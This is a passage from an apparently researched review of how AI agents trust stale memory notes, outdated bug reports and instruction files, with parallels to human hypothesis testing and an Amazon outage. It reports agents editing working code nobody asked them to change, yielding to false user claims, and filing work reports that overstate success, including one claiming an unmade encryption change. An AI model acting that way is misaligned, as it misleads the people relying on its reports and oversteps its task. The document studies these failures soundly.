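Software can also preserve a hedge when it writes the note. Kwon told the model that extracts facts from conversations to keep any hedge or attribution in the stored statement. For hedged hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Confident statements were still stored as confident, and agents continued to act on them. Unlike a general warning, the instruction adds caution only where the speaker hedged.

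Zhan and colleagues obtained a similar result on newer models. When they forced the software to store every claim tested, it gave too much authority to 56% of those from unauthorized sources. Also instructing it to record who made the claim, how uncertain it was and any endorsement by the user reduced this to 10%. This was a much larger improvement than Belem and colleagues got from instructions, perhaps because a note can keep its source even if its degree of certainty shifts slightly.

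An agent's own guesses need the same care, but according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), there are still few methods for deciding how far an agent should trust its own notes. The problem grows when several agents share a memory, because each can receive the same wrong entry.

Another option is to keep the original conversation. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that how much an AI summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover the missing material. *Mnemon* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps raw records alongside its consolidated notes. Removing the notes lowered the system's scores by roughly 2 to 6 points on most of the memory tests, so consolidation has some value. But *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that repeatedly condensed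 their experience into general lessons could improve at first and later do worse than agents with no memory.

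## Which inherited notes AI agents believe and which they check

Keeping the original records helps only if an agent opens them. An agent with hundreds of stored notes can open only a few of the records behind them, so it has to choose which ones to check. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested how language models make this choice when one of their notes is out of date. The models usually followed that note without checking it.

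### Six notes and two lookups

In the main scenario, a model acts as the growth agent of a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line notes, each marked with the day it was condensed from an archived record. The system prompt describes this memory as "generally reliable". On day 76, a competitor is undercutting the company's prices, and fewer new customers are finishing set-up. The agent can run one of five experiments, including a discount and a simpler set-up. It names the option it currently favours and may first ask for the records behind up to two notes.

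According to one of the notes, promotional pricing brought in 31% more new accounts, but renewals fell by 12 points and discounts are "unsuitable for repeat use". On day 79 the competitor cuts its prices again and more customers talk of leaving, which makes a discount tempting despite the note. The agent has to decide without further lookups.

Nakayashiki varied both the note and the facts. The note either included the limit on discounts or had a neutral remark in its place. The limit was either still in force or had been withdrawn in a later record, from day 68. According to that record, the fall in renewals came from an error in the analysis, and discounts were approved as a response to price competition. Of the four combinations, the dangerous ones are a note that includes a withdrawn limit and a note that omits a limit still in force. An agent deciding what to look up couldn't tell whether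 the limit was still in force, because the prompt was the same either way.

After the agent had named its two notes, the software returned two records under one of three policies: both records the agent had asked for, the discount record plus one of the agent's choices, or a random other record plus one of the agent's choices.

Episodes were scored by a fixed rule, without a judge. If the current record approved discounts, offering one was correct, and if it prohibited them, any action except offering one was correct. The rule is simple and repeatable, but it can count a well-argued alternative as a mistake. Three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models each went through every condition 25 times, for 1,800 episodes in total.

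### What the agents checked and decided

Agents asked for the discount record in 20.1% of episodes when the note included the limit and in 66.9% when it didn't. Picking two notes at random would have reached that record a third of the time. The table shows how many of 150 decisions were correct in each condition:

| Limit in the note? | Limit still in force? | Agent's own two choices | Discount record returned | Random record returned |
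|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 149 | 150 | 146 |
| Yes | No | 34 | 145 | 17 |
| No | Yes | 118 | 150 | 92 |
| No | No | 129 | 139 | 123 |

When the limit in the note was out of date, agents that chose their own lookups followed it in 116 of 150 decisions (77.3%). All 32 agents that opened the discount record decided correctly, compared with two of the 118 that didn't. Redirecting one of their two lookups to that record raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 of 150. In the other five, the agents acknowledged that the limit was gone but chose something else. Some agents that did this, in this run or its first repeat, distrusted a single, conveniently timed re-analysis, which is not unreasonable.

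Agents did worse when given a random record than when left to choose their own, because the random record sometimes replaced a discount record they had asked for. Nakayashiki fixed this flaw in a later run, where agents made 24 correct decisions with their own choices, 35 with a random record and 145 with the discount record. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the discount record, rather than from receiving a record they hadn't requested.

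The redirected lookup relied on Nakayashiki, who had written the scenario and knew which note was out of date. An agent at work has nobody to tell it that. The 145 therefore shows how much agents lost by looking elsewhere, but not how they could work out where to look.

It is less clear that the agents were careless. On day 76, no agent whose note contained the outdated limit planned to offer a discount, and checking an option they had already dropped would have left one fewer lookup for the option they favoured. By the time the second price cut made discounts attractive, they had no lookups left. When the limit was still in force, skipping the record did almost no harm. If one such note in fifty were out of date, redirecting the lookup would correct an outdated decision in about 1.5 of every hundred cases. Whether that justifies a lookup depends on the stakes, as in the checking rule, and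 Nakayashiki did not measure how often such notes go out of date. The 77.3% applies only once a note is stale, so it does not measure how often agents commit a verification lapse.

### Repeats with other wording, tasks and models

The result held in every repeat, although its size varied. These are the correct decisions when the limit in the note was out of date:

| Repeat | Agent's own choices | Critical record returned |
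|---|---|---|
| New wording of the note | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Purchasing task, original text | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Purchasing task, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

In the purchasing task, a note warns against depending on a cheap supplier that missed its delivery targets in three of four quarters. A later record reports two quarters of on-time deliveries and lifts the warning. The original text also said the current contract would expire in three days, although the new supplier needed six weeks to start. Of the 20 agents that received the later record and still refused to switch, 17 mentioned the deadline. Correcting that sentence reduced the refusals to four.

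Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Among the ten other models, Grok 4.6 opened the discount record in 88% of episodes, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b never opened it. A model's behaviour in one task also didn't reliably predict its behaviour in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 never opened the discount record in the main run's outdated-note condition, but it always opened the supplier's record in the corrected purchasing task, so redirecting its lookup in that task made no difference.

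Llama 4 Maverick made a different mistake. When it hadn't opened the discount record, it offered a discount about half the time, whether or not the limit was still in force. Some of its correct decisions were therefore lucky, because it went against the note without checking the record and the limit happened to be no longer in force.

One researcher did all these runs, using only two scenarios with six notes each. The runs are fairly strong evidence for the direction of the result on this kind of task, but not for the 77.3% figure.

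### More lookups, a rule and a date

Agents didn't avoid the discount note altogether. When Nakayashiki allowed between one and four lookups, they reached it more often than chance once they had four:

| Lookups allowed | Agents that asked for the discount record | Expected from random choice | Gain in correct decisions from redirecting a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 16.7% | not tested |
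| 2 | 17.0% | 33.3% | 76.7 points |
| 3 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 54.0 points |
| 4 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 10.7 points |

The agents seem to have ranked the note below two or three others. Allowing more lookups is an easy fix when there are six notes, but not when there are several hundred.

Adding a single sentence also worked. In another version of the task, three notes contained limits, and only the one on discounts was out of date. Nakayashiki told agents to prefer notes that "state a limit or prohibition on one of the candidate directions". When agents had two lookups, this raised the share that asked for the discount record from 10.0% to 99.7%, and correct decisions from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling agents to prefer the oldest notes had no effect when they had one lookup, so the content of the sentence mattered.

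The successful rule directs agents to limits but doesn't help them tell which limits are outdated. With only one lookup, 43.7% of agents chose the discount record, not far above the 33% expected from a random choice among the three limits, and two of the six models did worse than chance. With two lookups, the rule benefited from the scenario's design, because the outdated limit applied to the most tempting action. The rule wouldn't direct agents to an outdated note that contains no limit, such as an old server address.

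Showing dates did not help in the same way. In one experiment, each note showed the date of the latest record in its archive. For three of the six notes, including the one on discounts, that date was later than the note's own. Requests for the discount record fell from 19.3% without the dates to 15.3% with them, a difference that chance could explain. Agents instead made more requests for the record behind a note about simplifying sign-up, but that newer record only confirmed the note.

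This result doesn't show that dates are useless, because the prompt told agents that the archive would return the "original experiment record". An agent that took this literally had no reason to expect the newer one. Agents did use the dates when they were told to prefer limits with newer records. With one lookup, 98.7% of them chose the discount record. Only that note fitted the description, so this mainly shows that they could follow the instruction.

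The wording of an instruction to verify a particular note can strongly affect whether an agent follows it. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*, added a line to the agent's memory about which note to verify first. In one run, Claude Opus 5 never chose the intended note when the line gave only its number, but chose it in all 40 episodes when the line instead described a record that might overturn an option the agent wasn't planning to take. When the line gave both the description and the number, Opus 5 never chose the note. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed all three versions. On nine other models, the description worked only slightly better than the number (83.3% against 76.1%).

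Nobody has explained why adding a correct number made Opus 5 ignore a description it otherwise followed. An organization using such a rule would have to test the exact wording on the model it runs, and probably test it again after changing models.

### Cues that make an outdated note believable

Even an agent that has the current information in its prompt may follow an outdated note instead. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, studied this with four Qwen3 models, all small by current standards (the largest had 8 billion parameters). In one of their 150 scenarios of this type, a calendar entry in the prompt puts a meeting in Room B, and an outdated note puts it in Room A. The models had nothing to look up and only had to decide which text to follow.

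A plain outdated note misled the smallest model 19% of the time and the others almost never. But when the researchers made the note look more trustworthy, being larger no longer protected a model. In the most misleading version, the smallest model followed the note 63% of the time and the largest every time.

To separate the causes, Hu and Ramachandran switched four features on and off in all 16 combinations. They compared the eight versions that had a feature with the eight that didn't. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of answers that followed the outdated note:

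| Change to the outdated note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label marking it as notes | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current information | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Put it first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A falsely newer date affected the two larger models most. Making the date one day newer was enough to produce the effect, and a larger gap added little. The larger models were also better at reading dates in a separate test, so the effect was not due to a failure to notice the date. Restoring the label removed the effect.

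The date effect also appeared in two Llama models, at 53 points with 3 billion parameters and 41 points with 8 billion, but was only 6 points in a third with 1 billion. The effect of position is less general. Putting the note first made the smallest Qwen3 model more likely to follow it, but not the smallest Llama model.

Preferring the newer of two statements is usually sensible. A person who finds one meeting room in a calendar entry and another in a note written the next day might well go to the room in the note, assuming the meeting had moved. The models mistakenly let a date outweigh a source that the scenario treated as authoritative, though they had no way of knowing that the date was false. Real systems could produce the same problem without anyone lying. If software stamps a note with the day it last rewrote the text, rather than the date of the evidence, an old fact can look newer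 than the record that replaced it.

Documents can mislead agents too. When the researchers presented the same wrong statement as a document, it misled the smallest model 62% of the time, compared with 31% when they presented it as a memory. At 8 billion parameters, both versions did similarly little harm. Small models may therefore find an outdated wiki page more persuasive than an outdated note in memory.

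Adding the source and time to each item helped all four Qwen3 models, raising accuracy from 41% to 95% for the largest but only from 43% to 72% for the one with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the outdated item before the model saw it brought all four to between 95% and 100%, though something else has to identify that item first. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

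In one study, true dates barely changed what large models chose to check, while in the other, false dates strongly changed what small models believed. These results don't conflict, since the models and tasks differed. They suggest that adding dates to notes is a safeguard only if the agent also knows what the dates mean.

### How people choose what to test

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in people since Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each fitted, and they were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

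Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and tested it with more sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. Every answer was yes, so they grew confident in a wrong rule. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six proposed an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their ideas for every set that agreed, while the 22 whose first announcement was wrong proposed 0.24. The six also tested more sets before announcing, an average of 8 against 3.7 for the others. Even after Wason told students their rule was wrong, more than half of the next sets they proposed still fitted it.

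Wason took this as a failure to look for evidence that could prove a guess wrong. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, instead call the habit a *positive test strategy*, or testing cases where one expects a "yes". This strategy fails in Wason's task because the usual guess lies entirely inside the true rule, so every example of the guess also fits the rule and gets a "yes". If the true rule were narrower than the guess, only examples of the guess could expose the error. Testing cases where one expects a "no" therefore differs from testing cases that could prove the guess wrong.

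Klayman and Ha also worked out which test is more likely to expose a wrong guess. Let t be the share of all cases that have some property, and suppose the guess picks out about the same share. The cases the guess wrongly includes must then be as numerous as those it wrongly leaves out. It follows that

chance that a positive test fails = chance that a negative test fails × (1 − t) ÷ t

Suppose 100 of a firm's 1,000 wiki pages are out of date, and an engineer guesses that they are the 100 pages that mention an old server. Only 60 of those are out of date, and the other 40 outdated pages are elsewhere. If she opens a page that mentions the server, she has a 40% chance of finding that her guess is wrong. If she opens one of the other 900 pages, her chance is 40 in 900, or 4.4%. She is therefore nine times as likely to discover an error in her guess by checking a page she expects to be out of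 date.

The advantage holds whenever the property is present in fewer than half of all cases and the guess covers about as many cases as the property does. Klayman and Ha think these conditions are common, for example in diagnosing diseases. They don't claim that people work this out. People may use the strategy everywhere, including in tasks like Wason's where it doesn't work well, because it often does.

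### How far the likeness goes

Language models show a similar habit on Wason's task. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the task, with a range of hidden rules, to eleven model set-ups, most of them older than the models in Nakayashiki's studies. All eleven proposed more sets that agreed with their current guess than conflicted with it. Among the six that reasoned step by step before answering, prompts borrowed from studies of people raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. One of these prompts included an instruction to try a set with an opposite property.

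The habit doesn't fully explain these models' failures. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made three Qwen3 models more successful, even though they proposed a smaller proportion of conflicting sets. The hidden rules were also mostly broad, like Wason's, so the task favoured proposing conflicting sets.

There is better evidence that an agent's plan affects which notes it checks. In Nakayashiki's later experiments, six models were given one lookup and not told how to use it. They opened the record behind their current plan in 88.3% of episodes. In another experiment, the prompt described two plans, and a single character marked which was active. Changing that character changed how often agents opened the discount record by 78 percentage points, and by 82 in a repeat.

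People do this too, as NASA's Linda Ham did when she reread the October foam argument with the next launch in mind.

But these experiments don't identify what happens inside the model. An agent might check the note behind its plan because it expects confirmation, or because the prompt has made that note the most relevant one. The agent would make the same lookups in either case. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* describes the agents' behaviour as consistent with positive testing but does not settle the cause.

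The tasks also differ in a way that makes the agents look more reasonable than Wason's students. When a student's guess was too narrow, testing another example that fit it could never reveal the error. An agent that opens the record behind its plan may well find that the plan is bad, but it can't learn this way that an option it has rejected is now acceptable.

A limit on checks also matters more for the agents than it did for Wason's students. The students had up to 45 minutes to propose sets, but Wason asked them to propose as few as possible, and most stopped early. In the main run, the agents used every lookup they had, and with four they usually reached the discount note. This difference may partly reflect the set-up, because Klayman and Ha cite studies in which people also test more widely when they have enough tests and no pressure to answer quickly.

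The closest parallel may be one of Klayman and Ha's own examples, a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about passing over a good one. Such a director should check the applicants who look competent, not the ones who were rejected. It is often sensible for an agent to make the same tradeoff by checking only the notes behind its plan, which helps it avoid acting on a bad note but means it sometimes misses a good option.

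It stops being sensible when circumstances change and the rejected option becomes the obvious one. A director who suddenly needs a rare skill can go back to the rejected applications, but Nakayashiki's agents had to use their lookups on day 76, so they had none left when the second price cut came on day 79. Saving one lookup for the final decision might have helped them as much as the rule about limits did, but none of the experiments tested this.

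## Coding agents given outdated bug reports and instructions

The agents in Nakayashiki's experiments went wrong partly because they could open only one or two records. A coding agent, which edits and runs software, rarely faces such a limit. If a bug report describes a crash, the agent can run the program to see whether it still crashes. There is often reason to check, because another developer may have fixed the bug since someone reported it. Many reports are also duplicates of earlier ones, as much as 49% of the total in some collections.

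### Reports of bugs that were already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice that a reported bug has already been fixed. They took 200 real bug reports from popular Python projects, applied the developers' accepted fix, and gave agents each report as if the bug were still there. The right response was to leave the working code alone, though agents could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. The researchers used this benchmark, FixedBench, to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B in four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code.

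In the main experiment, agents could easily check whether the bug still existed because the software was ready to run and the latest entry in the project's change history was the fix. They still changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the history and left agents to install the software themselves, needless changes rose from 35% to 50% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 39.5% to 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a test to the main experiment that showed the bug was gone reduced the rates only to 27% and 30%.

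FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure, even a harmless one. In 87% of the runs where Sonnet 4.6 made needless changes, it fixed a similar problem that the report hadn't described, so a few of these edits may have been improvements. But nobody had asked for any of the edits, and someone would have to review each one.

The instructions that accompanied the report made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models needlessly changed the code:

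| Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. That instruction still implied there was something to fix. The agents made fewer needless changes only when the instruction also allowed for the possibility that the bug was gone. Neither model became worse at repairing unfixed bugs. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest.

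### Trust in the report or the urge to act

A coding agent may over-trust an outdated bug report, changing working code because it believes the report and never learns that the bug is gone. But it may also learn that the bug is gone and edit the code anyway, in which case the report did not mislead it.

To tell these apart, Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. Given only the bug report, Sonnet made needless changes in 70 of 200 runs. In 52 of those, it never acknowledged that the bug was gone, which is consistent with over-trust. In the other 18, it acknowledged this but still changed the code. The split is approximate because the labels only partly matched human ones and an agent can notice that a bug is gone without mentioning it.

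Comparing the instructions gives better evidence of a bias toward acting. When told to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was gone in 159 runs but left the code alone in only 131. In at least 28 runs, it edited code that it had found to be working. When the instruction also allowed it to change nothing, it acknowledged that the bug was gone about as often (162 runs) but left the code alone more often (161 runs). Telling an agent to check can therefore reduce over-trust without reducing the number of needless edits.

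Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency *action bias*. They suspect it comes from training, because most tasks used to train coding models require a change. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

All five models now have newer successors, but related tests suggest that the tendency persists. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models repair tasks that were impossible to finish without outside help. Agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to recognize this, yet in 34.0% of runs they continued until their budget ran out. Adding a tool for asking for help cut that share to 6.7%. Like permission to change nothing, the tool gave agents an acceptable way to stop.

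*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which users wrongly complain about working code. Agents made unnecessary edits after 56–80% of these complaints, depending on the model. The range fell to 23–50% when the agents first recorded which claims about the code they had tested.

Models differ widely in whether they challenge a false claim. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies in one agent program and in three of six in another. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this in six replies each. Six replies are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that results for one model or agent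 program may not apply to another.

### Bugs that were only half fixed

Agents that are told they may change nothing are more likely to leave a partly fixed bug in place. For 150 of the bugs, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the correct fix with a failed attempt by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agents now needed to change the code. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 71% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77%. With the instruction that had worked best on fixed bugs, these shares rose to 81% and 94%.

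Given only the report, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code for 29% of the half-fixed bugs and 35% of the fully fixed ones. The two sets of bugs were not identical, but Sonnet's decision to edit was evidently a poor indicator of whether the code needed a change.

Agents lost few repairs when given the instruction, because they seldom completed them without it. Sonnet's success rate on half-fixed bugs fell from 8.7% to 6.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%, both within the margin of error. If Sonnet's measured differences are accurate, the instruction would prevent about 16 needless edits per hundred fully fixed bugs and lose about three repairs per hundred half-fixed ones.

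That comparison treats the two mistakes as equally harmful, but they may not be. A reviewer can see a needless edit and reject it. If an agent follows the instruction and misses a half-fixed bug, it reports that the bug is gone, and someone may then close the accurate original report because of the agent's false one.

### Files of standing instructions

Many software projects also keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. It may describe the folders and list the team's conventions and the commands for running tests. Agent programs load it at the start of each session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), one in four popular, active projects on GitHub has such a file, and most of the instructions come without a reason. Agents therefore receive rules without their history, like the newcomers Levitt and March described.

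Instruction files such as AGENTS.md seem to affect how agents work more than whether they succeed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder with and without the files. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could be chance. Files written by models had no significant effect on success. Overall, the files raised running costs by more than 20%, because agents did more testing and exploring. Agents also followed the instructions closely. They used the tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

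Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, although 17 tasks were too few to rule out a moderate effect. In one project, the context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran it 2.4 times per attempt with the file and 3.7 times without. An accurate file can therefore save work without improving the final code.

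Files like these go out of date when the code changes around them. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing documentation checker on 356 projects. In 82 of them (23%), it flagged at least one reference to code that no longer existed. One of the researchers inspected 50 flagged references by hand and found that 32 were out of date, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. The checker also missed any reference added after the file was first created. Because of the false alarms and missed references, the true share could be lower or higher than 23%.

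Most references were still good. The checker flagged only 230 of 18,048 (1.3%), so an agent usually has good reason to follow one. But the files tend to accumulate old material. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files and found that developers frequently made small additions but deleted little.

Agents also consult instruction files far more than traditional documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions, in which agents read, searched or wrote documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files accounted for 35% of these occasions and the agents' own working notes for 25%. API reference pages, which documentation researchers have studied heavily, accounted for 1.3%.

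Agents ran a test within their next three actions 0.5% of the time after consulting a document, compared with 2.2% at other points. The gap remained after Gao and Chen controlled for the stage of the work, but it doesn't prove that reading made agents less careful, because they may read when they have nothing to test yet. Gao and Chen also saw no agent explicitly check code against a document, though they couldn't observe comparisons an agent made in its reasoning.

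### What one outdated line does

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested newer models on three real instructions that had become outdated. One gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Another was a procedure for adding a component that named an old folder, and the third gave the former location of a file. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs that the researchers had planted, with each instruction left as it was, corrected or deleted. The table shows how many runs used the outdated location:

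| Outdated instruction | Left as it was | Corrected | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

None of the bugs required the file named in the third instruction, so agents had no reason to look for it. They used the outdated procedure mainly when the bug report was vague. But Sonnet also searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs where the report named the correct part of the code, favouring the standing instruction over better information. Even with the procedure deleted, some agents guessed the old folder from how the code was organized.

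It was reasonable for agents to try the test command, since that was the quickest way to find out whether it worked, but they handled the result poorly. The command found no tests and ended with an error, but agents had usually added a step to shorten the output, and the system reported only that this last step had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check after fixing the bug ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

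Agents nearly always fixed the bug in the end, so a benchmark that scores only the final code would miss the problem. Sonnet needed a median of 7.8 actions with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, a difference that might not appear in a larger study.

No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. In the 133 runs where the agent used an outdated location, it mentioned the mismatch in only 21 final reports and never suggested correcting the file. The agents did what they had been asked, which was to fix a bug, but they left the outdated line in place for the next agent.

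Agents can edit these files when a task requires it. Gao and Chen found 692 sets of agent-submitted changes that altered an AGENTS.md file. A team could therefore tell agents to report or correct outdated lines, though Mehtiyev and colleagues did not test this.

Outdated coding conventions can do more lasting damage, because running the code may not reveal a conflict. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the instruction files of 40 Python projects prescribed different conventions from those in the existing code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of scored choices. Adding a one-sentence instruction to prioritize the existing code reversed this tendency.

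Agents are sometimes right to follow the instruction file when it conflicts with the code, since a team may write down a new convention before it changes the old code. In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, one convention was clearly better than the other. Agents chose it every time when the file recommended it, 33% of the time without guidance, and never when the file recommended the worse one.

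### Programmers and outdated comments

Programmers face the same problem with comments, the notes in source code that explain what it does. In their review of earlier research, Gao and Chen report that programmers often change code without updating its comments, and that mismatches are common and associated with bugs. Code that changes often or is poorly maintained may collect both bugs and outdated comments, so the association doesn't show that the comments mislead people into creating bugs.

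There is some direct evidence that people rely on comments without checking the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study by Ferdowsi and colleagues of how people check AI-written code. One participant relied on a comment describing something the code did not do. The comment had been wrong from the start rather than becoming outdated, but the mistake was the same. A 2004 study by Parsons and Saunders also found that developers who reuse existing material tend to anchor on it, staying too close to what is already there.

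None of this shows how often outdated comments mislead programmers, so the rates for agents can't be compared with a human rate. Research from before language models found that programmers relied more on code and colleagues than on documentation, and that they were selective in what they read because they worried about outdated material. These habits may give them some protection, since a colleague might know that a comment is old.

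### Work that agents report as finished

Coding agents also write records that others rely on. When an agent finishes a task, it reports what it changed and tested, and a developer may read only that report. Yang and colleagues compared 435 such reports from real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the logs supported.

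In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated the work's success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, a mistake that the test results alone would not have revealed.

Checking these reports is feasible, but only for someone who still has the logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the reports and the logs. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. A detector they built with the same model, using the kinds of error they had already identified, caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

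*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports a much smaller check with more ambiguous results. Lei and Lei examined ten announcements of completed fixes on their own platform, and four failed a check for the fix in the stated file. Two of those fixes were in other files and one was in another folder. In the fourth case, the relevant code was present, and they could not reproduce the reason for the failure. The human author also operated the account that made the announcements, so this is weak evidence about AI agents.

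An agent that takes over supposedly finished work may not notice what is missing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected software projects in which one agent had declared a task complete although its work failed some hidden tests. They gave other agents the same task and the unfinished code, without mentioning the earlier attempt. The table shows how often newer models succeeded on one set of 90 tasks:

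| Model | Starting from the original code | Starting from the unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% |

Every agent inspected the inherited changes, and none discarded them and started again. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. But the same models passed most of those tests when they started from the original code. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, because the agents relied on the earlier work to decide what was left to do instead of checking that work against the request.

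Agents could make this mistake and the seemingly opposite one, action bias, for a similar reason, because in both cases they may accept what they are given, whether a report that a bug exists or code that appears complete. That can't explain every failure. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it but couldn't finish.

Gemini 3.8 Flash showed misplaced trust more clearly on a task to add encryption. It inspected the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and finished without changing any files. It then reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." An earlier agent had also declared the work complete, but 11 hidden tests still failed.

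## The Amazon and Meta incidents of March 2026

The coding agents in those experiments themselves acted on unreliable records. In two incidents at Amazon and Meta in March 2026, an AI tool only gave advice, and an employee acted on it. The public information comes from the companies' own statements and from journalists who saw internal documents, so the evidence is much thinner than for the Columbia accident.

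### The outages at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had several outages in early March. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reported losses of about 120,000 orders on March 2, when shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and another 6.3 million on March 5. The March 5 outage lasted about six hours, during which shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment".

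The *Financial Times* then reported on a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the failures spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

Amazon published a reply on March 11. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not written the code in any of them. In that one incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

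Amazon called the outages "separate, unrelated operational issues" and did not say which one involved the wiki. It may have been the six-hour outage, since an engineer following bad advice could deploy faulty code that no AI had written, or it may have been a much smaller one. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether Amazon lost a few orders or millions because of the outdated page.

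### From the wiki page to the live system

Amazon has not published the page or said who maintained it, when someone last edited it, or what had changed since. "Outdated" suggests that the page was once correct, which would make it a stale record. An owner could have compared it with the current system and corrected it or marked it as old. Amazon has also not said whether anyone had that job.

The word "inferred" could mean that the AI tool repeated an instruction that no longer applied, or that it drew a conclusion the page never supported. Someone could have caught the first error by comparing the page with the live system, and the second by comparing the answer with the page. Amazon hasn't named the tool, although NDTV linked one of the outages to Q, the company's coding assistant. Amazon also hasn't said what the engineer asked, whether the answer linked to the page or gave its date,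 or whether the advice came with any caveats.

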